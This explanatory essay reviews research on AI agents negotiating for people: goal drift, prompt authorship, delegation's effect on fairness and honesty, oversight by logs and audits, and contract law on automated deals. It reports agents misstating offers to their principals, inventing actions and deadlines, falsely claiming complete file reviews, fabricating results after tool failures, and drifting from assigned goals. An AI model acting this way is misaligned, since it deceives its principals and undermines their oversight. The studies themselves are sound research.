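Half of the agents were told to be ruthless. The other half were also supposed to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. According to Clubic, the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. But on a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on average, while an agent running on Opus did 0.12 better than one running on Haiku. Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so this is stronger evidence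 about the effects of models and instructions than Project Deal, where people chose their own instructions.

Those scores came from Claude's ranking of the books, which was its guess at what the person would like. The participants had also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic compared the two rankings for every pair of those books. The agent and the person preferred the same book 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

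This may be surprisingly good for such a short conversation, as Anthropic says, but more than a third of the pairs are still in the wrong order. A stronger negotiator is better at getting the book it ranked first, but its principal might have picked a different one. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people, and much less because of how the agents traded. If so, replacing Haiku with Opus for the trading addresses the smaller problem.

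Colliander reports that the researchers suggest AI agents may need a certificate, much as human brokers need a licence, and a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The book rankings show how such a test could work. Before the agent trades anything, the client ranks ten options, the agent predicts the ranking, and the client checks where the two rankings differ. This takes a few minutes for books but would take much longer for someone buying a house. The test also wouldn't reveal that the client already owns an item, such as a snowboard, unless someone asked.

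## The used-car experiment: how a person's wishes reach the agent

Project Deal drew its agents' instructions from interviews, whereas Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write the instructions themselves in *Agentic Interactions*. Every participant had the same goal and the same facts about a used car, but their agents divided the gains from the sale very differently. Most of the variation depended on who had written the instructions.

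### One car and one goal

The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles and no reported accidents. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 of surplus to divide. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's agent. The researchers asked for instructions that would work in many situations and showed examples of good and bad ones. According to Grigory Bronevetsky's *Agentic Interactions* (2026), a summary of a talk Imas gave that January, bad prompts only set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while good ones described a strategy and the overall goal. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their prompts. Their agents then bargained with other participants' agents.

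The bonus was a participant's average surplus as buyer and seller, divided by 1,000. Someone whose buying agent gained $2,400 and whose selling agent gained $1,800 would receive $2.10. If the selling agent gained $500 more, the bonus would rise by only 25 cents. Some of the variation may therefore reflect how much effort people made for such a small reward.

For comparison, people also bargained over the same car directly, in real time, each as either a buyer or a seller. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports 299 participants with agents and 304 without, and a limit of 12 rounds per negotiation. eLLMo sells simulated customers and has a commercial interest in showing that instructions matter, so its interpretation deserves more caution than its description of the experiment.

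Participants were all paid for surplus, so they had the same reason to want a good price. This ruled out an obvious reason for different results. In a real sale, someone who needs a car tomorrow should give different instructions from someone who can wait until spring.

### How much depended on the author

Each agent faced many opponents, so the researchers could separate an agent's usual result from the luck of a single match. Suppose Ana's agent pays about $19,000 whoever is selling, and Ben's pays about $21,000. Their prompts probably explain the gap. If both agents paid anything from $19,000 to $21,000 depending on the match, their prompts would explain much less of the variation in price.

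According to Bronevetsky, differences between individual prompt authors accounted for about 73% of the variation in results. The other 27% could come from randomness in the model's replies or from the way two particular prompts interacted.

Participants also answered questions about themselves. eLLMo lists demographics, personality, attitudes to risk and waiting, behaviour in economic games, negotiating experience and a test of careful reasoning. Together these traits explained about 17% of the variation. Bronevetsky names demographics, behaviour in the games and negotiating experience as the strongest predictors.

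The text of the prompts explained about 63%. Imas and colleagues measured this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The 63% and the 17% overlap because the agents were not given the traits of the people who wrote the prompts, so experience or personality could affect the price only through what a person wrote.

Among people who bargained directly, women selling the car did worse than men, but eLLMo reports that women's selling agents did better than men's. The agents had no information about gender, so this reversal must also have come through the prompts. A difference between group averages is weak evidence about any one seller, so this result doesn't show that a woman should always send an agent.

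*Agentic Interactions* (2026) uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's own objective. eLLMo applies the term to the whole 83% that the measured traits don't explain. That is too generous, because 27 of those percentage points don't depend on who wrote the prompt. The other 56 do, but each person submitted only one prompt per role, so someone who hit on a good phrase by chance would look as fluent as someone who could do it again. Asking the same people to write new prompts a week later would help distinguish lasting skill from luck.

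In this market, a completed sale gives the two sides $4,000 in total whatever the price, an average of $2,000 each. A better prompt can take money from the other side or prevent failed talks, but teaching everyone to write better prompts wouldn't make everyone richer. For a principal whose agents already close every deal, machine fluency is valuable only if the counterpart has less of it.

### Prompts against models

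The researchers wanted to know whether agents running on the same model would produce more uniform results than people do. eLLMo found that the agents' results varied more, with 16.5% higher variance. Variance measures squared distances from the average, so the typical distance grew by only about 8%. If prices in direct bargaining were typically $1,000 away from the average, prices between agents would be about $1,080 away.

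Imas and colleagues also report that better models made little difference to the results. Anthropic found nearly the opposite in its two trading experiments, where the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no clear effect.

These findings can all be right, because a study can only show the effect of a factor that varies within it. Liang and Xu point out that Imas and colleagues varied the people, the MIT competition varied the prompts, and their own study varied the models' makers. The car experiment collected hundreds of complete playbooks, some presumably very poor, while Project Swap compared two instructions, both written by professionals. A buyer who already has a good prompt may gain more from a better model than from a slightly tougher prompt, but a buyer whose prompt is one careless line should probably rewrite it first.

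### From a wish to an instruction

The rest of this gap between person and agent is drift, which can start before the agent sends its first message. Suppose a buyer writes, "Get me a used Camry for under $20,000." She needs it by Friday, when she starts a new job, but this is so obvious to her that she doesn't mention it. The agent follows her instruction and buys a Camry for $18,700, but she can't collect it for three weeks.

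Imas and colleagues compare a prompt to an incomplete contract, which can't cover every situation. ANAC's programs avoid this problem because they start with exact preferences. The participants in the car experiment mostly avoided it too, since they had only one wish and the researchers had stated it for them. The 73% is therefore the effect of authorship among people who know exactly what they want. Bronevetsky adds in a summary that results could vary much more if principals wanted different things.

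Even careful instructions leave gaps. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of agents' loyalty, includes a long briefing from someone selling a 2019 Honda Civic. The seller is asking $15,000 and would accept as little as $12,000, but only from a clearly serious buyer who has walked away from other options. If the buyer offers less than $11,500, the agent should politely end the conversation. An offer of $11,800 is too low to accept but too high to end the talks, and the briefing doesn't include a counter-offer. It also doesn't explain how to tell whether a buyer has really walked away from other options.

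Other instructions mention the wish but leave the model to interpret it. A buyer might say "Get me the best deal you can" and mean the lowest price, but eLLMo suggests that an agent might take similar words to mean that it should avoid conflict, match the other side's tone or finish in as few rounds as possible. A model that has learned to be agreeable could accept $21,000 for the Camry and report that it got a good deal. The buyers' agents in Zhu and colleagues' simulation similarly treated a generous budget as a reason to settle early.

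*Agentic Interactions* calls this risk "specification hazard". A firm that worries about a human salesperson's effort can pay a commission, but it can't motivate a language model with money, so the result depends on how the model responds to its instructions. The principal can at least test those instructions in a practice negotiation. If the Camry buyer sees her agent accept the first price below $22,000, she might add, "Make at least three counter-offers before you accept anything."

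Practice can also reveal a forgotten wish. If the rehearsal ends with delivery in three weeks, she will probably remember Friday. But she has to read the terms to notice, and a practice seller who never raises the delivery date won't remind her.

### When the goal shifts during the task

An agent can also understand its mandate well at first and lose that understanding later. Suppose the buyer writes, "Only buy a car with no accident history, even if it costs more." Over the next two weeks, the agent exchanges 200 messages with dealers, who often say that a minor repair is harmless and would save $1,500. By the end, the agent is haggling over a repaired car. The buyer's instruction is still in the conversation, but it is a single line among many messages about saving money.

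The Camry negotiations were too short to test this well. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested it by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. They gave an agent one goal, such as maximising profit, then showed it material that favoured a conflicting goal, such as reducing carbon emissions. Employees and investors complained by email, and news articles praised competitors who had pursued the conflicting goal. None of this material directly told the agent to change its goal.

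The agent could buy stocks that suited one goal or the other, so the researchers could measure drift from its purchases instead of its explanations. If an agent put 80% of its available money into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. The researchers ran each test 20 times with different random events.

When the original instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models' scores averaged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was lower emissions and the pressure favoured profit, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, so the models were not just drifting towards profit. Drift fell significantly in every case when a stronger instruction called the assigned goal the "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other. With that instruction, the best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than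 100,000 tokens, or very roughly 75,000 words.

Arike and colleagues also told some agents to pursue a temporary goal first and then return to the main one. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. As their history grew longer, agents seemed more inclined to continue its pattern. If this also applies to bargaining, an agent that has conceded a little in each of its last ten messages may concede again in the eleventh because it has been conceding.

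Those four models are now old. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted during 30 rounds of pressure, but GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, still did.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over another model's work. The researchers let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 rounds, then gave its full history to another model for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini-2.5-Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reason before acting resisted better, but Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash often identified the right goal without fully pursuing it. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently. In a harder test, with a longer history that included a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

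A company could easily create such a handover by using a cheap model for routine messages and a better one to close the deal. If the cheap model has spent a week discussing repaired cars, the better model may keep discussing them. It might be safer to give the better model the buyer's original instruction and a short list of current offers instead of the whole conversation, though Menon and colleagues didn't test this.

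The researchers tested what happens when the principal changes the mandate. After 15 rounds, they rewrote the original instruction to call for lower emissions instead of profit, without announcing the change in a message. Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 was much better at switching, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. A buyer who decides halfway through that she wants a hybrid could face the same problem if she only edits the settings, so she should check that the agent's next message is about hybrids.

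In another test, the original instruction called for profit and a later user message called for lower emissions. The two GPT-5 models always followed the original instruction. Gemini-2.5-Flash and the standard Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the later message, even though they had resisted indirect pressure. Following a later message is reasonable if it comes from the principal. But on the MIT platform the counterpart's messages also arrived as user messages, so an agent with this habit could work for the other side.

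None of these experiments involved bargaining. Menon and colleagues also tested a simulated emergency room, where the agent was told to put insured patients first while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest. The effects of inheriting another model's history depended heavily on the setting, so a good score in the investment test doesn't guarantee a good result when buying a car.

### How delegation changes the principal

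People may also want, or allow themselves, different things when an agent acts for them. In the car experiment, an equal split meant a price of $20,000. eLLMo reports that about 35% of direct negotiations ended at that price, compared with about 14% of those between agents, and concludes that social norms weaken under delegation. But the study compares final prices, and an agent told to "aim for a fair deal" may fail to get one. The drop could come from greedier instructions or from how the models bargain.

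Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch looked more directly at what people choose, and found that delegation made people fairer. Their 2018 paper, *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*, reports four experiments. The first used the ultimatum and impunity games, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both players with nothing in the ultimatum game, but the proposer still keeps their share in the impunity game. People who programmed an agent to make the offer offered more than people who made it themselves, even in the impunity game, where they had no reason to fear a refusal.

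In the second experiment, people acting through agents were also less willing to accept unfair offers. In the third, which involved no agents, people decided in advance how they would respond to each situation, and this too could make them fairer. De Melo and colleagues think that planning ahead leads people to consider both sides and rely on general rules such as fairness. In the fourth experiment, a negotiation, people with agents were less likely to reach an agreement with an unfair counterpart, so their principles could prevent a deal.

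Nils Köbis and colleagues found that delegation made people less honest. Their 2025 *Nature* paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give a program explicit rules for what to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set the program's goal between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

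Setting a goal let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. In later studies, participants gave written instructions to language models or to human agents. They didn't always request more cheating from the models than from the human agents, but the models were far more likely to carry out a fully dishonest request. Explicit prohibitions made the models refuse more often, though usually not every time.

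De Melo's participants decided how to treat another player, whereas Köbis's could misreport a die roll, which took money from the researchers and had no obvious victim. De Melo's participants also chose each of their agent's offers in advance, which is closer to Köbis's explicit rules than to setting a goal on a dial. But Köbis's participants were less honest when they gave explicit rules than when they reported for themselves, so the form of delegation doesn't fully explain why the results conflict.

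A typical instruction for buying or selling a car is closer to the dial. A seller who would never lie about an accident might write, "Get me at least $19,000," and not ask how the agent does it. An experiment could test whether this happens in bargaining by giving sellers a car with a known fault. Some sellers would answer the buyer's questions themselves, some would write rules for an agent's answers, and others would only set a price target. Researchers could then compare how many buyers in each group were told about the fault.

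## Adviser, coach or delegate: what people hand over and what they still understand

A car seller who doesn't want an agent to answer buyers' questions can still ask one for advice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of dividing the work between a person and an AI. An adviser recommends a move, which the person can send, change or ignore. A coach comments on a move after the person has drafted it. A delegate makes the move itself, and the person can read its reasons but can't stop it. People liked the adviser best, but groups earned the most when they had access to a delegate.

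### A game with coloured chips

The researchers, from Harvard and Google DeepMind, recruited 324 people online to play in groups of three. They excluded any group in which someone didn't finish, which left 243 people. Each group played three games, one with each kind of help, in random order. At every turn, players could use the AI or act alone. All three kinds of help used Gemini-2.5-Flash with nearly the same instructions, so the model's ability didn't vary.

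Each of the three players starts with ten chips in each of four colours, green, red, blue and purple. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. The other colours are worth between $0.10 and $1.00, with values that differ between players, and each player knows only their own. On their turn, a player offers chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two privately accept or refuse, and if both accept, the software picks one at random to make the trade. Each player makes three offers and answers six. A player's score is the increase in the value of their chips, as a share of the most the group could have gained in total if everyone had known each other's values.

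| Help available | Used for making offers | Used for answering offers | Group's score | Average player's score | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 54.9% | 28.5% | 54.3% | 18.1% | 44.0% |
| Coach | 43.4% | 27.3% | 56.3% | 18.8% | 15.2% |
| Delegate | 48.5% | 26.4% | 62.1% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| None | – | – | 53.7% | 17.9% | 21.4% |

Only the delegate seems to have made much difference, and the evidence for that is weak. With three kinds of help, one could easily look good by luck. After the researchers corrected for this, the probability of a gain this large arising by chance was 10% for groups and 20% for individual players. The scores without AI also come from an earlier experiment with different people, though the rules and pay were the same. Players' bonuses averaged $4.50, so the delegate's advantage over no AI was worth very roughly 65 cents a game.

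Players who never used the delegate to make an offer did at least as well as those who did, scoring 21.8% on average compared with 20.1%. Zhu, Thain and colleagues think the delegate's offers improved the market for everyone, because those offers were larger and left more for the person who accepted. But players chose whether to delegate, so those who didn't may have been better traders. And if the delegate's offers helped everyone, players should have gained more when the other two used it more often, but the researchers found no such relationship.

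### Why people preferred the adviser

The researchers call the result a mismatch between preference and performance. Many players who chose the adviser mentioned control, and one wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Players who wanted no AI often said they didn't trust it. The instructions didn't include information about how well the model played, so some people may have kept control because they had no reason to think the AI was better.

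Preferring to keep the final say isn't clearly a mistake. It cost people perhaps 65 cents a game, if anything. Some of the delegate's benefit apparently went to people who hadn't used it, so a player who cared only about money would have wanted the other two players to delegate.

It is harder to explain why the adviser helped so little when it ran on the same model. Players consulted it for 54.9% of their offers and sent its recommendations unchanged 70.6% of the time, so about 39% of all offers in those games were the AI's own, compared with 48.5% in the delegate games. That difference seems too small to account for most of the gap in group scores, unless people tended to reject the most valuable recommendations, as the researchers believe they did.

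An earlier study of the same game, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gives some support for this. In it, 216 people played without help, and then language models and a statistical program played with the same starting chips and values. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for. Many said they were trying to be fair, even though they were playing with strangers they would never meet. An offer of nine chips for six looks wrong to someone who follows that rule, even if it is profitable.

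The language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave more away. They often offered several chips for one and sometimes proposed trades that lost them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers. In the four-colour game, GPT-4o and the human players both scored 54%, and Gemini scored 37%. These are old models, but the tie shows that negotiators can reach the same score in different ways. Giving away as much as GPT-4o did would be dangerous against an opponent that asked for more.

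The statistical program was such an opponent. It listed the values that the other players might have, calculated its expected gain from each possible offer and made the best one. After every reply, it ruled out values that didn't fit. If Ben had plenty of red chips and refused to trade five of them for five blue ones, the program ruled out the possibility that he valued blue above red. It asked for more chips than it gave, and the others often refused, but groups of these programs scored between 74% and 80%. The model behind *Choose Your Agent*, which its designers call superhuman, scored 59.5% when it played all three roles.

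The program's reasoning depends on opponents who accept every profitable offer, as its copies did. If a person refused an offer because it was insulting, the program would misjudge that person's values. Qian and colleagues never mixed people, language models and programs in one group, so the scores don't show which would do best against the others.

### One trade under three arrangements

Suppose Ana values red chips at $0.80 each and blue ones at $0.20, while Ben values red at $0.60 and blue at $0.70. Both would gain from trading, but neither knows the other's values. Without help, Ana would offer three blue chips for three red ones.

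With a delegate, Ana presses a button, and about ten seconds later (the model's average response time in the experiment) the delegate offers nine blue chips for six red ones. Ben accepts. Ana gains $3.00 and Ben gains $2.70. Ana can read a short explanation, but the trade goes ahead whether or not she does.

The adviser takes the same ten seconds to recommend the same offer. Ana spends another 20 seconds on it. Her screen shows that she would gain $3.00, but giving nine chips for six bothers her, so she changes the offer to three for three. She gains $1.80 and Ben gains $0.30.

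With the coach, she spends 30 seconds drafting her three-for-three offer and waits ten seconds for comments. The coach points out that Ben has been collecting blue chips and that she has few turns left, so a larger offer might be better. After another 20 seconds, she offers six blue chips for five red ones. She gains $2.80 and Ben gains $1.20. Participants often stuck with their first choice, though. After hearing from the coach, they kept their original offer about 70% of the time and their original answer to someone else's offer 96% of the time.

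| Arrangement | Time before the offer | Ana's gain | What Ana has had to think about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 10 seconds | $3.00 | Nothing |
| Adviser | 30 seconds | $1.80 | Whether she likes the recommended offer |
| Coach | 60 seconds | $2.80 | Her own plan and its weaknesses |

Ana had a better offer available than the one the delegate made. Nine blue chips for nine red would have given her $5.40 and still left Ben 90 cents better off. She can't learn this from the trade, so she may think the delegate did as well as anyone could. The same lack of comparison made weaker agents hard to spot in Project Deal.

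Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that the coach makes people think because they must form a plan first, whereas they can adopt an adviser's recommendation without understanding it. That is plausible, but the surveys covered trust, effort and satisfaction, and didn't test whether players could explain their trades.

Players in the chip game lost nothing by responding slowly, because they took turns in a fixed order. In Rubinstein's model, slower responses would reduce a player's share. If Ana were dividing $1,000 with an equally patient opponent whose agent always took ten seconds, she would get $500 with the delegate, $250 with the adviser and about $143 with the coach. The researchers also tried a stronger model, but it took more than 40 seconds to respond, which they judged too slow for a live game. Better advice can therefore add delay before the player starts reading it.

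A principal can get some of the benefit of staying involved, without slowing the exchange of offers, by talking to the agent before bargaining begins. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In half of them, the agent received its principal's preferences in writing. In the other half, it could consult a principal, played by another language model, who also had to approve the final deal. Payouts were 13.7% higher on average when the principal was present. When the principal talked to the agent only at the start and then gave empty replies such as "I'll leave it to you", payouts were still 7% higher, about half the gain.

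An hour with a real principal might help less, because a simulated one answers every question immediately and keeps the same goals throughout. The benefit also disappeared in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods. Doing well in those games depends on finding useful swaps as well as holding out for more.

### Too many deals, and terms too complex to judge

People can no longer read every deal once their agents make even a fairly modest number. At ten seconds per deal, a principal whose agent closes 200 a day would spend more than half an hour a day reading them. Krier's million tiny transactions would take nearly 350 eight-hour days. Ten seconds is enough to check a price against a limit, but not to find out whether another seller was cheaper.

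A single deal can also be too complicated. In the chip game, a player with two colours begins with about 37 possible offers that would benefit them and might benefit someone else. With three colours there are about 121, and with four about 251. The human players reported about the same mental effort in all three versions, perhaps because they were using a simple rule such as trading equal numbers of chips. Their scores fell from 60% with two colours to 54% with four.

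The screen at least calculated what each trade was worth to the player. A supplier approving a contract has no such figure for a longer payment schedule combined with a weaker right to terminate. The supplier can reject a good deal because it looks lopsided, as Ana did, or approve a bad one because the concessions look balanced. Ratification also gives the supplier less bargaining strength, because the other side has little to fear from a principal who can't recognise a bad offer.

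An agent could explain the terms by their consequences, such as "If the buyer cancels in March, you lose about $8,000." But the supplier then depends on the agent's estimate. Splitting the contract into simpler ones would make each easier to judge, though it could prevent the trades between issues that make complex contracts worthwhile. When the stakes are high enough, the supplier may do better to pay a lawyer for an hour than to study a longer explanation from the agent.

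### When agents stopped using English

A principal who has time to read the messages still needs to understand them. In 2017, Facebook's AI researchers found that two negotiating programs could stop writing normal English if they learned by practising with each other. The press soon turned this into a story about a company that panicked and switched off machines with a secret language.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had trained the programs to divide books, hats and balls. The items were worth ten points in total to each side, but each valued them differently and didn't know the other's values. The researchers first trained a program to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so they had it practise against another program and rewarded it for the points it won.

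When both programs learned from this practice, their messages drifted away from English. Snopes quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explaining that "There was no reward to sticking to English language." Points depended only on how the programs divided the items, so a program could repeat a phrase or drop half a sentence without losing points if it still got a good deal.

To fix the problem, the researchers stopped updating the second program. It continued to write like the people it had imitated, so the first program had to stay intelligible to it. The researchers also retrained the first program on the human conversations after every four rounds of practice. The paper describes both steps, and Facebook explained the problem in its announcement of the research.

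At the end of July 2017, several newspapers reported that Facebook had rushed to shut down its chatbots, and Britain's Sun asked whether machines were taking over. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) corrected the story on 1 August. It printed some of the supposed language, in which one program kept repeating that balls "have zero to me to me to me", and reported that the researchers had fixed a bug so they could read their own results. The Independent says the company did end those chats, but quotes Lewis's reason: "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". The researchers changed the training because it wasn't producing what they wanted. Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017) reports that Batra objected to the coverage.

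Ryan Lowe, an AI researcher then at McGill University, told The Register that for agents with a narrow task, something like Morse code is often more efficient than sentences. Two companies whose agents exchanged thousands of offers would have a similar reason to drop English, since shorter messages are faster and cheaper. Today's language models write English because developers trained them to, but further training that rewarded only good prices might make them less likely to. A marketplace could require agents to state every offer in a standard readable form, which would add a few words to each message.

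Readable English doesn't guarantee understanding either. Facebook's programs learned to show interest in an item they didn't value, then give it up as if making a sacrifice. A principal could understand every word of such a conversation and still be wrong about how much either side valued each item.

### Reports that leave things out or make them up

Most principals will read the agent's report instead of the negotiation. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents misbehaved towards their own principals in 14.3% of the games where a principal was present. For example, one agent told its principal that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another reported a counter-offer that it never sent. A third said it would close the deal unless the principal objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

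The invented deadline is especially worrying for a principal who wants to review deals, because the agent uses the speed of the negotiation as an excuse to skip the review. Misbehaviour had no clear relationship with payouts, so a good price was no sign of an honest report. The 14.3% figure combines misreported facts, invented actions and false urgency, and a language model classified the messages. Nobody knows yet how real users would affect the rate, but agents misbehaved even when the principal sent only neutral replies, so the misbehaviour didn't depend on a demanding principal.

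Tests outside negotiation have found much higher rates. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code for a payments service. The files were short enough for every model to read them all. The researchers compared each agent's report with the record of which files it had opened.

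The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs produced a misleading report. In just over half of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

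A buyer's agent does similar work to reviewing files when it collects quotes, though file review isn't bargaining. "I compared all 12 suppliers" is the same kind of statement as "I reviewed all 12 files", and a buyer who believes it has no reason to look further. The measure was also lenient, because an agent got credit for a file after seeing a single line found only in that file.

Some false reports begin with a technical failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents in situations where they couldn't finish the task normally. For example, when a download failed, an agent might invent the file's contents, save them and report success. All 11 showed this kind of behaviour. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents made something up in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. They either stated a value that the failed tool never returned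 or invented a reason for not giving one. A negotiating agent that can't load a rival shop's website might similarly report an invented price of $95.

*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an honest mistake, where an agent faithfully reports a mistaken judgement, from dishonesty, where the report contradicts the agent's own judgement. If an agent believes a seller's false promise of delivery by Friday and passes it on, the principal needs an agent that checks promises better, but better checking won't help if the agent has already noticed that Friday is impossible and still tells the principal to expect delivery then.

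An agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions. Suppose an agent reports, "I accepted $90 because no other seller would go lower." The record can show whether it asked other sellers and what they answered, but not whether those answers led it to accept or whether it would have taken the first offer anyway. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' written explanations left out what had influenced their answers.

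### Summaries, logs and sample audits

A short summary after each deal barely slows a negotiation, because the agent can write it once the bargaining is over. It causes real delay only if the principal must approve it first. The main weakness is that the agent writes about its own work. Ordinary software could instead fill in the price, the number of sellers contacted and the best offer refused, and leave the agent to explain only the choice. For Ana's trade, it could show what she gave, what she received and how much she gained.

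Better instructions also help. In the tests of failed tools, adding one sentence that gave agents a specific way to report a failure cut dishonest answers about tenfold. The agent's answer then contained a marker that simple software could find. The researchers audited nine widely used sets of instructions, and none explained what to do when a tool failed. Most of the problem also disappeared when the tool's response clearly stated that it had failed, so the people who build the tools can provide part of the remedy.

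Logs, which record every message and action, don't slow the negotiation either, but they give a principal who already had too many deals to read even more text. They are most useful when a program checks them. A program could compare the $52 in an agent's report with the $48 in the other side's message and alert the principal before they approve anything. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* checks whether an agent fulfills its duties in simulated negotiations without asking another language model, which avoids using one unreliable model to judge another. But someone has to write down each duty in advance, and no program can check for a wish that the principal never mentioned. The agent also must not be able to edit the log.

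To find problems that a program can't recognise, a principal could read a random sample of deals in full. If 5% of an agent's deals contain a mistake that a careful reader would notice, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading them at five minutes each takes five hours, whether the agent made 1,000 deals or a million. The audit happens after the deals close, so it doesn't delay them, but it can't prevent the losses it finds.

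Reviewing a random sample of deals can reveal an agent's habits but can easily miss a rare disaster. If one deal in 1,000 is ruinous, a sample of 60 will miss it 94% of the time. The principal should therefore approve the largest deals individually. If ten of the 1,000 are worth more than $500 and each approval takes six hours, only those ten are delayed, and the other 990 can still close in seconds. A counterpart that learns of the rule could split a $2,000 sale into five sales of $400, so the limit should also apply to the total that the agent commits to any one party.

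## Who is bound, and whom the representative must serve

A deal made by an AI agent will usually bind the principal even if she would never have approved it, because contract law treats the agent as a tool she chose to use. Whether she can recover any loss from the company that supplied the agent is much less settled.

### Why a deal that nobody read can be binding

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The law has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it (UNCITRAL, 2025). The rule applies whether a program dealt with a person or another program. It also covers software that doesn't follow fixed rules, such as a language model.

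A court can still refuse on other grounds, such as an agreement that a human must take part. Suppose a buyer's agent writes, "I agree to $90, subject to my client's approval." There is no sale until the buyer approves. If she only told the agent privately to check with her, and it accepts unconditionally without checking, the seller can probably hold her to the deal. A principal who wants to approve deals before they become binding should therefore make sure the counterpart knows this, either from the agent's messages or from the marketplace's rules.

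Article 7 covers attribution, or linking what the software did to a person. The parties can agree on a method in advance, but if they don't, the action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A woman who tells an assistant to buy her a bicycle for at most $100 meets all three tests, even if a technology company runs the assistant on its own servers. She doesn't have to know about each step the software took.

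Attributing an AI system's actions to its user doesn't settle who finally bears the loss. UNCITRAL leaves the law of agency unchanged and doesn't regulate the relationship between users and the companies that supply their systems. If the assistant makes a mistake, the seller can seek compensation from the buyer, and the buyer has to rely on her contract with the supplier for any compensation of her own.

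The main American statute reaches a similar result. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. It also lets someone who accidentally orders ten lamps from a shop's program cancel the order if the program gave them no chance to correct the error, provided that they report it promptly, return the lamps and haven't benefited from them. But this protection covers only errors that individuals make themselves. If their own agent orders the ten lamps by mistake, they have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, so they can lose this protection by delegating.

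### When the result is a surprise

Under the Model Law, a surprising result is no reason to deny attribution. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a party who uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of what it produces. Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception if the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

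Suppose a shop's agent misplaces a decimal point and sells a $1,000 sofa for $10. The shop could not reasonably have expected this, and any buyer would suspect an error, so the buyer can't rely on the deal. If the agent instead sells the sofa for $850 when the shop had told it never to go below $900, the buyer has no reason to suspect anything, and the shop has to deliver. A buyer whose agent exceeds her budget is also bound by the deal, because the seller never saw the budget.

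The first condition may also become harder to meet as people learn how agents fail. The guide says that information about how a system works can affect what its user should have expected, but it notes that users may not understand such information. A supplier's warning that its agent sometimes exceeds spending limits could therefore weaken the user's case.

Article 8 gives little help to someone whose agent was tricked into a poor deal within its limits. For example, a chair buyer whose agent revealed its limit to Inject+Voss had authorised the $120 it paid, so she could hardly call the price unexpected. A claim of fraud or misrepresentation would be stronger, because the seller's agent falsely promised that the seller wouldn't see her answer.

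The second condition is harder to apply when both sides use software, because neither program knows anything in the legal sense. The drafters considered a rule on this but left the question to judges.

### Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts

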